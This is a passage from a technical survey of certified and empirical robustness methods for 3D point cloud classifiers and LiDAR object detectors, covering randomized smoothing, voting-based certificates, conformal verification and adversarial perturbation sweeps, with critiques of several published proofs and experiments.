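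Non-maximum suppression could still delete that box and keep a less accurate one with a higher score. Cheng therefore merged the overlapping boxes into one that contained them all. With up to 20 boxes for a single car, the merged box could be 60 percent wider and 30 percent longer. A car 1.6 metres wide would then take up 2.56 metres, which could make a passable gap look blocked.

To make the predictions robust, Cheng also added interval bounds to the training. The bounds allow the features three layers before the output to change by up to 0.001, and the penalty has to be zero for the whole resulting range. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover PIXOR's placement of the points in its grid or most of the network's layers. It doesn't establish how far a point can move before a feature changes by more than 0.001. It also holds only for scans in the training data on which the penalty has reached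 zero.

Cheng reported that some networks with standard training already met this condition. But the code printed in the paper computes the last layer's bounds incorrectly. The ends of a feature's range must be swapped when its weight is negative, and the code does this in the two preceding layers but not in the last. With weights of 1 and −1 and two features that each range from 0 to 1, it would give zero for both bounds, although the true range is −1 to 1. The reported result is therefore not a proof, even for changes to the features.

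More recent work on detectors includes probabilistic guarantees. In NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues used random sampling to check three of the 72 properties in the benchmark for TinyYOLO, an image detector from the verification competition. All three held with high probability. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that combine several sensors, and its guarantee is probably statistical too.

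## Guarantees from voting and random sampling

A layer-by-layer proof needs bounds for every operation in the network, which is why voxel grids and neighbour searches are so hard to handle. Other methods need only the network's outputs. They run the network on many altered copies or parts of a cloud, take a vote over the resulting labels, and use the vote count to calculate how much an attacker would have to change the cloud to alter the outcome. The guarantee covers this new voting classifier, not the original network, and usually has a small probability of being wrong.

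### Adding noise to every point

Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the usual form of randomized smoothing, for images, in 2019. The method adds independent Gaussian noise to every input value, which for a point cloud means every coordinate of every point. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the network is most likely to give a noisy copy of the input.

Let p_A be the share of copies that get this label and p_B the share that get the runner-up. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed label stays the same for every change to the cloud with an ℓ2 norm below

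R = ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The formula works because shifting the cloud shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new distributions overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. In the worst case, the network switches labels at a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's shift. If 90 percent of the copies are on the correct side, the original cloud is 1.28σ from that boundary. Moving the cloud half this distance toward the boundary leaves 74 percent of the copies on the correct side, and moving it the whole distance leaves 50 percent.

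Nobody can compute the shares exactly, so they have to be estimated by sampling. Suppose 930 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "chair". A standard confidence bound then puts p_A at 0.90 or more, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of error, and p_B can be at most 0.10. With σ = 0.1, the radius is

R = 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.128

If the estimate is correct, the guarantee covers every cloud within the radius, including clouds that nobody sampled.

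A radius of 0.128 is small compared with the noise, which moves a cloud of 1,024 points by an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5. Spread evenly over all coordinates, it allows each one to shift by only 0.0023. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the confidence bound on p_A is 0.993, so R cannot exceed 2.46σ.

In 2022, *TPC* reported results for this kind of smoothing on ModelNet40. With 256 points, 84.2 percent of the test objects had a correct and certified label at an ℓ2 norm of 0.05, and 77.3 percent at 0.1. Shifting every coordinate by 0.0036 gives a norm of 0.1. The provably trained network of Lorenz and colleagues reached 67 percent at a shift of 0.01, which is almost three times as large. But the smoothing guarantee also covers moving a single point by 0.1, so neither guarantee includes the other.

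### Random subsets of points

Gaussian noise cannot cover added or removed points, because they change the number of coordinates. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) therefore classifies random subsets of the cloud and takes a vote over the labels. By default, it draws 10,000 subsets of 16 points each and labels them with a network trained on such subsets. It abstains if the vote counts for the top two labels are too close.

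A subset without any modified points gets the same label as before. If a share s of the subsets contains modified points, an attacker can take at most s from the winning label and give it to the runner-up. The label is therefore safe as long as

s < ½(p_A − p_B)

With 30 modified points in a cloud of 2,048, about 21 percent of the subsets contain at least one modified point, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 42 percentage points. Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed only up to 86 modified points, because with 87, more than half of the subsets contain at least one.

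On ModelNet40, PointGuard with PointNet gave a correct, certified label for 69.7 percent of objects when an attacker could modify any 30 points. The allowed error probability was 0.01 percent per cloud. An attack of the same size reduced ordinary PointNet's accuracy to zero.

Deleting points gives the attacker less power, because every subset of the remaining points is also a subset of the original cloud. PointGuard certified 73.4 percent of objects against 50 deleted points and 53.5 percent against 150.

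Liu and colleagues also report that Gaussian smoothing certified nothing against 30 modified points, but this is a poor test of smoothing. Smoothing protects against small movements of many points rather than the arbitrary changes to a few that PointGuard covers. Liu and colleagues assumed that a modified point could move as far as 3.46, the diagonal of a cube with sides of 2. With σ = 0.5, covering one such point takes a radius of almost 7σ, which would require trillions of noisy copies.

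### PointCert's deterministic vote

PointCert (Zhang, 2023) removes the probability of error. It divides the cloud into m separate sub-clouds, so each point affects only one vote. A hash function turns a point's coordinates into a large, random-looking number, and the remainder after division by m determines the point's sub-cloud. A point with the same coordinates always goes to the same sub-cloud, whatever other points the cloud contains.

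Let M_c be the number of votes for the winning class c, and M_r the number for some other class r. Adding or deleting a point changes one sub-cloud, while modifying a point can change two because the point may move from one sub-cloud to another. If each change can affect at most τ sub-clouds, t changes can affect at most τt.

In the worst case, every affected sub-cloud switches its vote from c to r. Class c then has M_c − τt votes and r has M_r + τt. Class c still wins, or at least ties, if

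M_c − τt ≥ M_r + τt

which means that

t ≤ (M_c − M_r) / (2τ)

Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed list. If a rival class r comes before the predicted class c, c loses a tie, so its lead must be reduced by one before dividing. The number of changes that PointCert can certify is the smallest result over all rival classes, rounded down.

Suppose 400 sub-clouds produce 230 votes for "chair", 90 for "stool" and 80 for other classes. "Chair" leads by 140 votes and comes first in the list.

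- For added or deleted points, t = 140 / 2 = 70. After 70 changes, the vote could be tied at 160 each, and "chair" wins the tie. One more change could make it 159 to 161.
- For modified points, t = 140 / 4 = 35.

If "stool" came first, the limits would be 69 and 34.

The argument relies only on counting votes, so it holds for any network that always gives the same sub-cloud the same label. The rounding errors that Szász and colleagues exploited don't invalidate it, as long as they are the same every time.

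Zhang tested PointCert on ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points, each divided into 400 sub-clouds of about 25 points. PointCert gave a correct and certified label for 79 percent of objects when an attacker could change 50 points. PointGuard certified none in the same test, but Zhang had set its subset size to 256 points to give both methods similar accuracy without an attack. About 73 percent of subsets that large contain at least one of 50 modified points, so PointGuard could not have certified anything. Smaller subsets let PointGuard tolerate more changes but reduce its accuracy.

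Fixing PointGuard's random seed would also make it deterministic, but this would weaken the guarantee because, in the worst case, a single added point could affect every subset.

Even with a unanimous vote of 400 sub-clouds, PointCert guarantees its prediction against at most 200 added or deleted points, or 100 modified ones. Slight scanner noise or a tiny rotation modifies almost every point, and the hash function then assigns the points to different sub-clouds, so PointCert guarantees nothing in that case.

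### Random rotations and other deformations

For rotations and other deformations, smoothing can add noise to the few parameters that describe the deformation instead of to the coordinates. For rotations, the network labels many randomly rotated copies of the point cloud. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees and the same vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius formula guarantees the label for rotations of up to 25.6 degrees. The radius is again 1.28 standard deviations, which allowed only a tiny shift of each coordinate but covers a large range for a single angle.

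The formula requires two successive transformations to add up. Rotating by 10 degrees and then by 5 about the same axis is the same as rotating by 15. Tapering does not add up in this way, since applying it twice gives

(1 + θ₁z)(1 + θ₂z) = 1 + (θ₁ + θ₂)z + θ₁θ₂z²

and the last term makes this a different kind of deformation. TPC therefore goes back to noise on the coordinates for tapering. It certifies the cloud at a series of taper values and makes sure that the certified regions overlap. For tapers of up to 0.2 either way on 64 points, dividing the range into M steps leaves every tapered cloud within an ℓ2 distance of 0.8/M of a tested one. If each tested cloud has a radius of 0.128, seven steps are enough. Rotations about arbitrary axes don't add up either, and TPC treats them similarly.

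*TPC* compares its results with those of 3DCertify on ModelNet40, using clouds of 64 points. Its table shows the percentage of all test objects that were both correctly classified and certified. Lorenz and colleagues reported the percentage certified among correctly classified objects only, so the 3DCertify figures are lower in this table than in theirs.

| Change, either way | TPC | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|
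| Rotation, one axis, 60° | 83.8 | 81.0 |
| Rotation, one axis, 180° | 81.3 | not reported |
| Rotation, three axes, 5° | 69.2 | 49.6 |
| Shearing, 0.03 | 83.4 | 59.8 |
| Twisting, 20° | 83.8 | 20.3 |
| Tapering, 0.2 | 76.5 | 23.9 |

TPC's guarantees hold with 99.9 percent confidence, while 3DCertify's are deterministic. TPC also trained its networks on transformed clouds, separately for each type of transformation, which may account for part of the difference. The smoothed classifier for twists differs from the one for rotations, so the table's rows don't describe a single system that resists every transformation listed.

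Larger clouds help TPC, because PointNet becomes more accurate and global max pooling causes no loss of precision. For rotations of up to 3 degrees, going from 128 to 1,024 points raised TPC's share from 87.4 to 90.5 percent, while 3DCertify's fell by more than half.

*3DeformRS*, also from 2022, applied the same idea to four networks, with 1,000 samples per cloud and an error probability of 0.1 percent. For rotations, it draws the angle uniformly between −λ and λ, which gives a certified radius of λ(p_A − p_B). For a 3-degree rotation of 1,024 points, the reported certificate for PointNet is three times as large as 3DCertify's and took a twentieth of the time to compute. The table shows the average certified radius on ModelNet40, in radians for rotation.

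| Network | Rotation, one axis | Twisting | Shearing | Independent shifts (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 2.64 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| PointNet++ | 1.45 | 1.66 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| DGCNN | 1.29 | 1.78 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| CurveNet | 0.76 | 1.51 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

PointNet's average rotation radius was about 151 degrees, probably because its training included random rotations about the same axis. On ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scanned real objects, PointNet was trained without these rotations and its average radius was only 17 degrees. These averages use the best noise level for each perturbation size, so a single smoothed classifier may not reach them.

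3DeformRS also lists radii for tapering and for rotations about several axes. Its theorem covers changes to the deformation parameter inside the smoothing. This is equivalent to deforming the cloud beforehand only if applying two deformations in turn is the same as applying one with the sum of their parameters. Tapering and rotations about several axes don't meet this condition, so their radii need a further argument.

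### The frequency-domain certificate

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* describes FreqCert, the most recent of the voting methods, which dates from November 2025 and groups points by their role in the overall shape. FreqCert connects neighbouring points into a graph and computes patterns that vary slowly or quickly across it, like low and high notes in a sound. It finds the pattern in which each point is strongest, then draws 32 overlapping sub-clouds of 128 points from different frequency bands. The network labels each sub-cloud, and a majority vote decides the final label.

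On ModelNet40 with 1,024 points, FreqCert's reported certified accuracy stays above zero for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 0.12, while the Gaussian smoothing baseline certifies nothing beyond 0.02. On ScanObjectNN, FreqCert's certified accuracy falls faster but remains above the baseline's.

The smoothing baseline was weak. Its noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, half the radius of the sphere that holds the cloud. With better noise levels, 3DeformRS had reached an average certified radius of 0.10 for DGCNN on the same dataset and with the same number of points. TPC had certified point clouds against ℓ2 perturbations in 2022, although the paper presents FreqCert as the first certificate to do so.

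FreqCert's printed proof also has gaps. It allows 15 of the 32 sub-clouds to change their votes, however close the vote is. If the correct class wins by 17 to 15, two changed votes are enough to reverse the result. PointCert avoids this mistake by using the actual lead in votes.

A more basic problem is that the proof is meant to show only that points stay in the same frequency bands. The points still move within their sub-clouds, which may change the labels the network gives those sub-clouds, and the proof does not limit these changes.

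The algebra also contains errors. One step relies on 2x + x² being smaller than x/2, which is false for every positive x. In another, the square root of the number of frequencies moves from the denominator to the numerator. With the 128 frequencies used, this error makes the final radius 64 times larger than the preceding step supports.

FreqCert may still be a useful defence, since its accuracy stayed above 70 percent against a gradient-based attack with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0. But the published proof does not establish its certified accuracy on either dataset.

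### Conformal verification

NNV3, released in 2026, includes a probabilistic mode that analyses the original network instead of a vote. It samples inputs from the permitted set and trains a simpler model to imitate the network's outputs. It then applies conformal inference, which measures the simpler model's errors on fresh samples and enlarges that model's output set to allow for them. NNV3 then checks whether the enlarged set contains any forbidden outputs.

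Tumlin and colleagues guarantee, with at least 99.9 percent confidence, that the enlarged set contains the output for a new random input with at least 99.9 percent probability. This takes 9,230 fresh samples, which is just enough if the second-largest error sets the margin. If more than 0.1 percent of all inputs had errors larger than the margin, the chance of seeing at most one of them among 9,230 samples would be only about 0.1 percent.

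In conformal verification, up to one input in a thousand may produce an output outside the set, and so may violate the property, even when the sampling has gone well. In smoothing, the only uncertainty is whether the sample gave a correct estimate of the vote shares. If it did, the guarantee holds for every cloud within the radius.

An attacker looks for these inputs, and random sampling can miss them. Suppose the correct class's lead changes by w for each unit of movement in any of 3,072 coordinates. If every coordinate moves randomly by up to epsilon, the change in the lead has a standard deviation of 32 × w × epsilon. An attacker who moves every coordinate in the harmful direction reduces the lead by 3,072 × w × epsilon, or 96 standard deviations. Random tests would almost never eliminate a lead of ten standard deviations, but the attacker could do so with about a tenth of the permitted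 movement.

Conformal verification is better suited to random disturbances, such as scanner noise, if the samples follow the same distribution as the noise. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on the image detector TinyYOLO, where each property took 111 to 132 seconds to verify on a GPU. They report no test on point clouds.

### Computation, accuracy and choice of network

The voting methods certify only the smoothed classifier, whose output is the result of the vote. The certificate does not apply if a car runs the original PointNet once per object. To rely on it, the car would have to run the full vote for each object while driving.

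Smoothing with 1,000 copies takes about 1,000 times as much computation as one ordinary prediction. PointPillars can process 62 scans per second, so 1,000 copies of a single scan would take 16 seconds. Using 100 copies would reduce this to 1.6 seconds, but even a unanimous vote could then certify a radius of only 1.5σ at the same confidence.

By default, PointGuard processes 160,000 points for a cloud of 2,048, about 78 times as many as usual. PointCert needs much less computation because each point appears in only one of its sub-clouds, and it took less than 0.51 seconds per cloud in Zhang's tests.

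Voting can also reduce accuracy. More noise, smaller subsets or more sub-clouds allow larger certificates but make each vote less reliable. Random rotations seem to reduce accuracy less when the network has been trained on them. TPC's certified share of 90.5 percent for small rotations is about as high as the original PointNet's ordinary accuracy.

The main advantage of these methods is that they work with any architecture, because their formulas use only the final labels. A T-Net doesn't loosen the guarantee, and a point that crosses a voxel boundary or changes its neighbours in DGCNN needs no special treatment. This let 3DeformRS certify smoothed versions of PointNet++ and DGCNN in 2022, although the search described earlier found no deterministic proof for either network itself. Zhang also tested PointCert with DGCNN and found nearly the same certified accuracy as with PointNet. That guarantee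 is deterministic, but it covers a vote among 400 small parts of the cloud rather than DGCNN's answer for the whole cloud.

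## Estimating robustness with adversarial perturbation sweeps

When no proof is available, researchers can attack a set of test inputs at a series of epsilon values and record the network's accuracy at each one. This perturbation sweep needs the network's outputs and usually its gradients, but no bounds on any layer, so it works even on networks with T-Nets and on complete LiDAR detectors. Sarker and colleagues presented PCV as a point-cloud verifier, but it performs this kind of sweep.

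### What an attack can show

A proof gives a lower bound on a cloud's true limit, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. A failed attack gives neither, because if one attack fails at an epsilon of 0.02, a different one might succeed at 0.001.

Mu and colleagues computed certified radii for, and ran attacks on, a nine-layer PointNet with average pooling and no T-Net, using clouds of 64 points. The certified radius averaged 0.0044, while the PGD and CW attacks needed average shifts of 0.0166 and 0.0231 to change the prediction. The smallest shift that changes the prediction therefore averages between 0.0044 and 0.0166.

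CW searches for the smallest change that works, but here it found larger changes than PGD. On the max-pooling version of the network, CW found the smaller change, 0.0201 compared with 0.0277 for PGD. Since neither attack reliably finds the smaller change, an evaluation should run both and keep the smaller result for each cloud.

Both attacks can also be far from the best possible one. On the average-pooling network, Mu and colleagues found that PGD needed changes with an average ℓ2 norm of 0.4624, and CW needed 0.3873. A cloud of 64 points has 192 coordinates, so moving each coordinate by up to 0.0166 gives an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.0166 × √192 = 0.23. If the averages cover the same clouds, the attack that shifted coordinates independently found smaller changes on average than either attack designed for the ℓ2 norm.

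### How FGSM, PGD and CW work

All three attacks use the gradient of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce by adjusting the weights. The attacks keep the weights fixed and change the input to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the loss for the correct label. The sign is +1 or −1 for each coordinate with a nonzero gradient, so each of those coordinates moves by the full epsilon. For a linear function, no other change of this size produces a larger increase. The neuron with weights (1, −1, 0.5), for example, reaches its upper bound of 0.325 at the corner of the box that one signed step would reach.

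FGSM can miss errors in a nonlinear network because it chooses its direction based only on how the scores change near the original input. The small network with two multiplications is correct at p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 but not robust at epsilon 1, since it is wrong at p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1. Near the original input, lowering either value reduces the correct class's lead, so FGSM lowers both and ends at p₁ = 0 and p₂ = −1. Both scores are zero there, and a tie doesn't count as an error in this example, so the attack fails.

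Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a coordinate has moved by more than epsilon, PGD moves it back to the limit. On the small network, PGD also fails if it starts from the original input, because it lowers both values until the scores reach zero and the gradient disappears.

A random starting point can help PGD find an error. At p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.8, the network is still correct, but the gradient now points towards a lower p₁ and a higher p₂. One step of 0.1 leads to p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.9, where the scores are 0.18 and 0.54 and the network is wrong. Careful evaluations therefore restart PGD from several random points.

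The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive as long as the correct class leads, so it doesn't need a fixed epsilon. It gives a separate distance for each cloud, but the search can get stuck, so this distance is only an upper bound on the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

### The PCV experiment

Sarker and colleagues trained a PointNet classifier on ten ModelNet classes, with 3,991 training clouds and 908 validation clouds of 1,024 points each. The training and validation counts match the sizes of the ModelNet10 training and test sets in TIB's *ModelNet10, ModelNet40, and ScanObjectNN*, so the validation clouds probably come from the benchmark's test set.

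PCV perturbs each validation cloud with one FGSM step, adds Gaussian noise scaled by the same epsilon, and clips every coordinate to the range from 0 to 1. It then compares the network's accuracy on the perturbed clouds with its accuracy on the originals. The sweep covered seven values of epsilon from 0 to 0.30 and took about 75 minutes, or 0.7 seconds per cloud for each value.

Accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower at a perturbation level of 0.05 than at 0. It fell by about 20 points between 0.15 and 0.20, to 43.1 percent. Between 0.25 and 0.30 it fell to about 10 percent, the level of random guessing with ten classes. Sarker and colleagues call 0.20 the tipping point.

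The paper defines the tipping point in two ways. In the text, it is where accuracy falls below 50 percent. In the algorithm, it is where accuracy falls to half its original value or less, so an accuracy of 43.1 percent qualifies only if the original accuracy was at least 86.2 percent. The paper justifies the 50 percent threshold by noting that a classifier has at least two classes, but the classifier it tests has ten.

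Neither definition describes local robustness, which concerns one cloud at a time. A drop of 5 percentage points means that about 45 more of the 908 clouds are misclassified at an epsilon of 0.05 than at 0. The tipping point is four times as large as the 0.05 epsilon.

### Reachable sets in PCV

Sarker and colleagues describe PCV as a reachability method. They define a set of possible outputs for each layer, and computing or enclosing these sets would be layer-wise verification.

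The published algorithm doesn't compute any of them. For each cloud and each epsilon, it classifies the original, calculates the gradient, creates one perturbed cloud and classifies that. An over-approximation contains every output the network can produce, but this procedure finds only one. PCV is therefore closer to DNNF, the tool for finding counterexamples that Sarker and colleagues had failed to run on their PointNet.

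The printed algorithm also contains errors. It adds to the count for original accuracy when the network misclassifies a cloud. For perturbed clouds, it counts predictions that stay the same, whether or not they are correct. When it finds an adversarial example, it saves the original cloud instead of the perturbed one. These may be misprints, since the reported accuracy falls as one would expect from a correct count.

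### How far PCV moves the points

An epsilon of 0.20 is 20 times the 0.01 used in many certificates. For a car scaled to the unit sphere, it means each point can move up to about 40 centimetres along each axis, or about 70 centimetres in total. A network that fails when points move that far could still be robust to ordinary scanner errors.

The noise makes the actual shifts larger still. If its standard deviation equals epsilon, about 52 percent of the coordinates move by more than epsilon before clipping, and the largest of the 3,072 shifts is typically about 4.5 times epsilon. A wrong label at 0.20 therefore shows only that the cloud's true limit is at most the largest shift in the changed cloud, which can exceed 0.20.

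PCV may nevertheless overestimate the network's robustness. The network lost only about 5 points of accuracy at 0.05, although the PGD attack by Mu and colleagues fooled a five-layer PointNet with average shifts of 0.0345 on clouds of the same size. The two networks differ, but PCV's single step may have missed many adversarial examples. Sarker and colleagues say their combination of gradient and noise is stronger than FGSM, but they don't report results for FGSM alone.

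The epsilon values probably come from image recognition. *Adversarial Example Generation*, a PyTorch tutorial (Inkawhich, 2018), attacks a network that reads handwritten digits. It uses the same seven epsilons and the same clipping, and discusses the results in nearly the same words. The network's accuracy falls from 99.1 percent without an attack to 48.6 percent at 0.20 and 14.1 percent at 0.30. In an image, an epsilon of 0.20 changes each pixel by up to a fifth of the range from black to white, and the digit often remains readable. That is a different kind of change from moving every point of an object by a third of its radius.

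### The effect of clipping

Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 makes sense for pixels, because no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. But the usual preprocessing for PointNet centres each cloud on zero, so about half the coordinates are negative, and clipping would set them to zero.

Clipping would move a point at (−0.6, 0.3, −0.2) to (0, 0.3, 0), even with an epsilon of zero. Its x-coordinate would change by 0.6, three times the epsilon at the tipping point. If the points were spread evenly around the centre, only an eighth of them would stay where they were, and another eighth would move to the origin. The sweep would then largely measure the damage from clipping.

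This problem disappears if the clouds are scaled to between 0 and 1 beforehand, as they are in a MathWorks PointNet example. Sarker and colleagues call 0 to 1 the original range of their data, but the tutorial uses the same phrase for pixels, so the scaling needs to be checked in PCV's code. The results make centred clouds less likely, because a network would be unlikely to reach about 63 percent accuracy at an epsilon of 0.15 if most of each object's shape were lost.

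If the clouds did range from 0 to 1, the epsilons would be harder to compare with those in certificates. That range is half as wide as the range from −1 to 1, so a shift of 0.20 would correspond to about 0.40 in a cloud scaled to the unit sphere.

### Several attacks instead of one

A network can look robust to one attack and fail almost completely under another. *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three networks on ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024 points with 11 attacks. The table shows the undefended networks' accuracy, in percent, under four of those attacks. The KNN attack moves points but is designed to keep them close to their neighbours, which makes the change harder to notice.

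| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| CW-based shifts | 0.0 | 80.9 | 4.3 |
| PGD | 11.7 | 48.2 | 30.6 |
| KNN | 4.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Removing important points | 36.1 | 58.8 | 58.1 |

The KNN attack cuts PointNet++'s accuracy to 1.9 percent, but the CW-based attack alone would make PointNet++ seem far more robust than PointNet. One possible reason for the difference is that PointNet++ software often starts farthest-point sampling at a random point, so a perturbation that barely succeeds can fail when the network classifies the same cloud again with different centres.

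The PointNets with T-Nets that Mu and colleagues attacked are a similar case. PGD succeeded in fewer than 10 percent of attempts, so a sweep based on it would have shown almost no loss of accuracy, even though CW found adversarial examples.

An average over several attacks can also hide the worst one. PointNet's accuracy averaged 6.0 percent over the 11 attacks, but five of them reduced it to zero. A stricter measure counts a point cloud as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

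### Attacks that take the defence into account

*APC* presents a small network that defends a classifier by moving the points of an attacked cloud back towards their original positions before classification. The network raised PointNet's average accuracy over the 11 attacks from 6.0 to 84.7 percent and lowered its accuracy on unchanged clouds by only one percentage point. It takes about two milliseconds per cloud.

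Jung and colleagues give the attacker full access to the classifier and call this the hardest setting for a defence, but their attacks target the classifier without the defence in front of it. An attacker who knows about the defence could calculate gradients through both networks and look for changes that survive the correction. Such an adaptive attack might reduce the 84.7 percent considerably.

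Earlier defences give reason to expect this. Mu and colleagues cite work in which stronger attacks broke defences for images and for point clouds. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) found that simple defences such as flipping the cloud help little when the attacker knows about them.

A defence can also overfit to the attacks it was trained on. When Jung and colleagues trained their defence on one attack at a time, accuracy averaged 86.2 percent against that attack and 74.8 percent against the others. The final version trains on three attacks, all of which are among the 11 used to test it. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, 2023) reports an average accuracy of 83.45 percent across various attacks for a combination of defences.

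### Limits for individual clouds and a noise control

An accuracy curve omits most of a sweep's information about individual clouds. If FGSM causes a misclassification at an epsilon of 0.05 but overshoots and fails at 0.10, the cloud is still not robust at 0.10, because the smaller shift is also permitted there. Recording the smallest successful shift for each cloud keeps the accuracy curve from rising as epsilon grows and allows each shift to be compared with the same cloud's certified radius.

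A sweep should also include random changes of the same size. For PCV, this would involve replacing the gradient's signs with random ones and keeping the noise and clipping. If accuracy fell just as far, the gradient would have contributed little, and the fall would reflect sensitivity to noise or clipping more than to adversarial attacks.

If the network is roughly linear near the cloud, the gradient step should do far more harm than random shifts, whose effects across the 3,072 coordinates mostly cancel.

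A stronger attack such as 40-step PGD needs about 40 times as many gradient calculations as FGSM, so PCV's 75-minute run would take roughly two days, and ten restarts would multiply that by ten. A sweep can save time by skipping clouds that the network already misclassifies under a faster attack.

### Sweeps on LiDAR detectors

The 2022 study by Zhang, Hou and Yuan covers eight LiDAR detectors and two driving datasets, KITTI and Waymo. Its attacks shift, remove or add points. For shifts, each point can move by between 0.5 and 10 centimetres, and the stronger attacks take 40 steps. The results are ratios of mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for detectors. A ratio of 100 percent means the attack had no effect.

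Moving points was generally the most effective and least noticeable attack, but it was difficult to carry out on voxel networks, as the results for the detector SECOND show. SECOND describes each voxel by the mean position of its points, so all points in a voxel have the same gradient and move together. The gradient also does not account for points crossing into another voxel. The table gives mAP ratios in percent for PGD on KITTI.

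| Largest shift | Voxels fixed | Voxels recomputed | Recomputed, attack direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 99.6 | 101.3 | 97.7 |
| 5 cm | 99.4 | 101.8 | 92.0 |
| 7 cm | 99.2 | 103.2 | 85.7 |
| 10 cm | 98.6 | 93.8 | 70.8 |

When the voxels were recomputed, as they are in a real detector, the ordinary attack at 7 centimetres slightly improved SECOND's score. Zhang and colleagues then moved the points in the opposite direction, and the score fell by 14 percent. If they had stopped after the first attack, SECOND would have looked immune to shifts of this size.

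Which attack direction is more harmful depends on the voxel grid. With horizontal voxel sides of 20 centimetres instead of 5, the ordinary attack at 10 centimetres reduced the ratio to 89.6 percent, while the reversed attack left it at 101.8 percent. A sweep on a voxel network should therefore try both directions and keep the more harmful result for each scan.

### Hi-ALPS

In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) tested six detectors without using gradients. They argue that a strong attack makes it unclear whether the detector is weak or the attack is unusually good. Their tests instead use the simple rule that the outermost points matter most because they define an object's outline.

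The tests have five levels, applied to the points of each detected object in the KITTI validation scans:

1. Move random points in random directions.
2. Move random points towards the centre of the object's box.
3. Move the outermost points towards the centre.
4. Add or remove points at random.
5. Add or remove points in the outer part of the object.

Each test changed either a quarter or half of the object's points. Random movement at level 1 had no significant effect on any detector. With half the points changed, mAP fell to around 75 percent of its original value at level 2 and to less than half at level 5. Three repetitions differed by at most 3 percent.

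Levels 1 and 2 differ in how far points can move as well as in which direction, so level 1 is an imperfect noise control for level 2. At level 1, a point can move by at most 1 percent of the box's diagonal, which is about 4.6 centimetres for a car 4 metres long, 1.6 metres wide and 1.5 metres high. At level 2, it can move all the way to the centre, which is up to 2.3 metres for the same car. The drop between the two levels may come mainly from this difference in distance.

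Higher levels also aren't always harder. With a quarter of the points changed, PointRCNN, PointPillars and VoxSeT performed better at level 5 than at level 4.

Any permitted change that causes an error shows that a network is not locally robust, however strong the attack that found it. The concern of Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari applies instead to robustness rankings, which can depend heavily on the attack. For example, PointRCNN, which processes points directly, kept most of its performance in *Hi-ALPS*, but Zhang and colleagues count it among the vulnerable detectors and found voxel networks more robust to shifted points.

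Zhang and colleagues also concluded that PointPillars' way of combining points within a pillar makes it less robust to shifted points. But *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that pillar-based detectors resisted such shifts. The ranking from one sweep is therefore not enough to choose a detector for a car.

### Changes that a scanner could record

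Zhang and colleagues consider their perturbations plausible even without an attacker, because LiDAR scanners make range errors, rain and snow scatter the beam, and the car moves during a scan. These effects can shift points by a few centimetres, but they are very unlikely to move thousands of points at once in exactly the directions that harm a particular network.

An attacker who interferes with the scanner's pulses can move points only along their rays, but the shift attacks move them in any direction. Moving points towards the centre of a car, as in *Hi-ALPS*, also moves many off their rays. An attack restricted to rays would have fewer options, so its successes would be more relevant to a real scanner. It could also use the sensor's range error as epsilon, instead of increasing epsilon until accuracy collapses.

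### Use in a safety argument

Successful attacks are the most reliable results of a sweep, since anyone can confirm the error by rerunning the network on the changed cloud. If a detector must tolerate every range error of up to 2 centimetres, one counterexample within that limit is enough to reject it. Engineers can also keep the counterexamples and test each new version of the network on them.

Accuracy under attack only estimates how often the attack used succeeds on similar inputs. With 908 clouds, PCV's 43.1 percent has a sampling error of about 3 points either way. This margin accounts for the choice of clouds but not for the possibility of a better attack. It also applies only to complete computer models of furniture and other household objects, not to partly hidden cars in a scan.

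Tests with random disturbances can put a bound on the probability of error. If a detector makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials with realistic noise, its error rate under that noise is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This calculation doesn't work for failed adversarial attacks, because an attack doesn't sample the permitted changes at random.

Attacks and proofs are most useful together, because proofs set a lower bound on the share of robust clouds and attacks set an upper bound. Suppose a verifier proves robustness for 60 of 100 clouds at some epsilon, and attacks succeed on 25 of the others. The robust share is then between 60 and 75 percent, and engineers know which 15 clouds need a tighter proof or a stronger attack. For the LiDAR detectors in these sweeps, the proved share is zero, so attacks can only lower the upper bound.

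A safety argument must also include errors on unchanged data. In *Hi-ALPS*, the six detectors missed between 25 and 31 percent of labelled cars before any attack, counting a car as found only if the predicted box overlapped the labelled one by at least 0.7. With a required overlap of 0.5 and any class label accepted, they missed 11 to 15 percent of objects. An mAP ratio does not show these errors because it compares each detector only with its own performance on the original scans.
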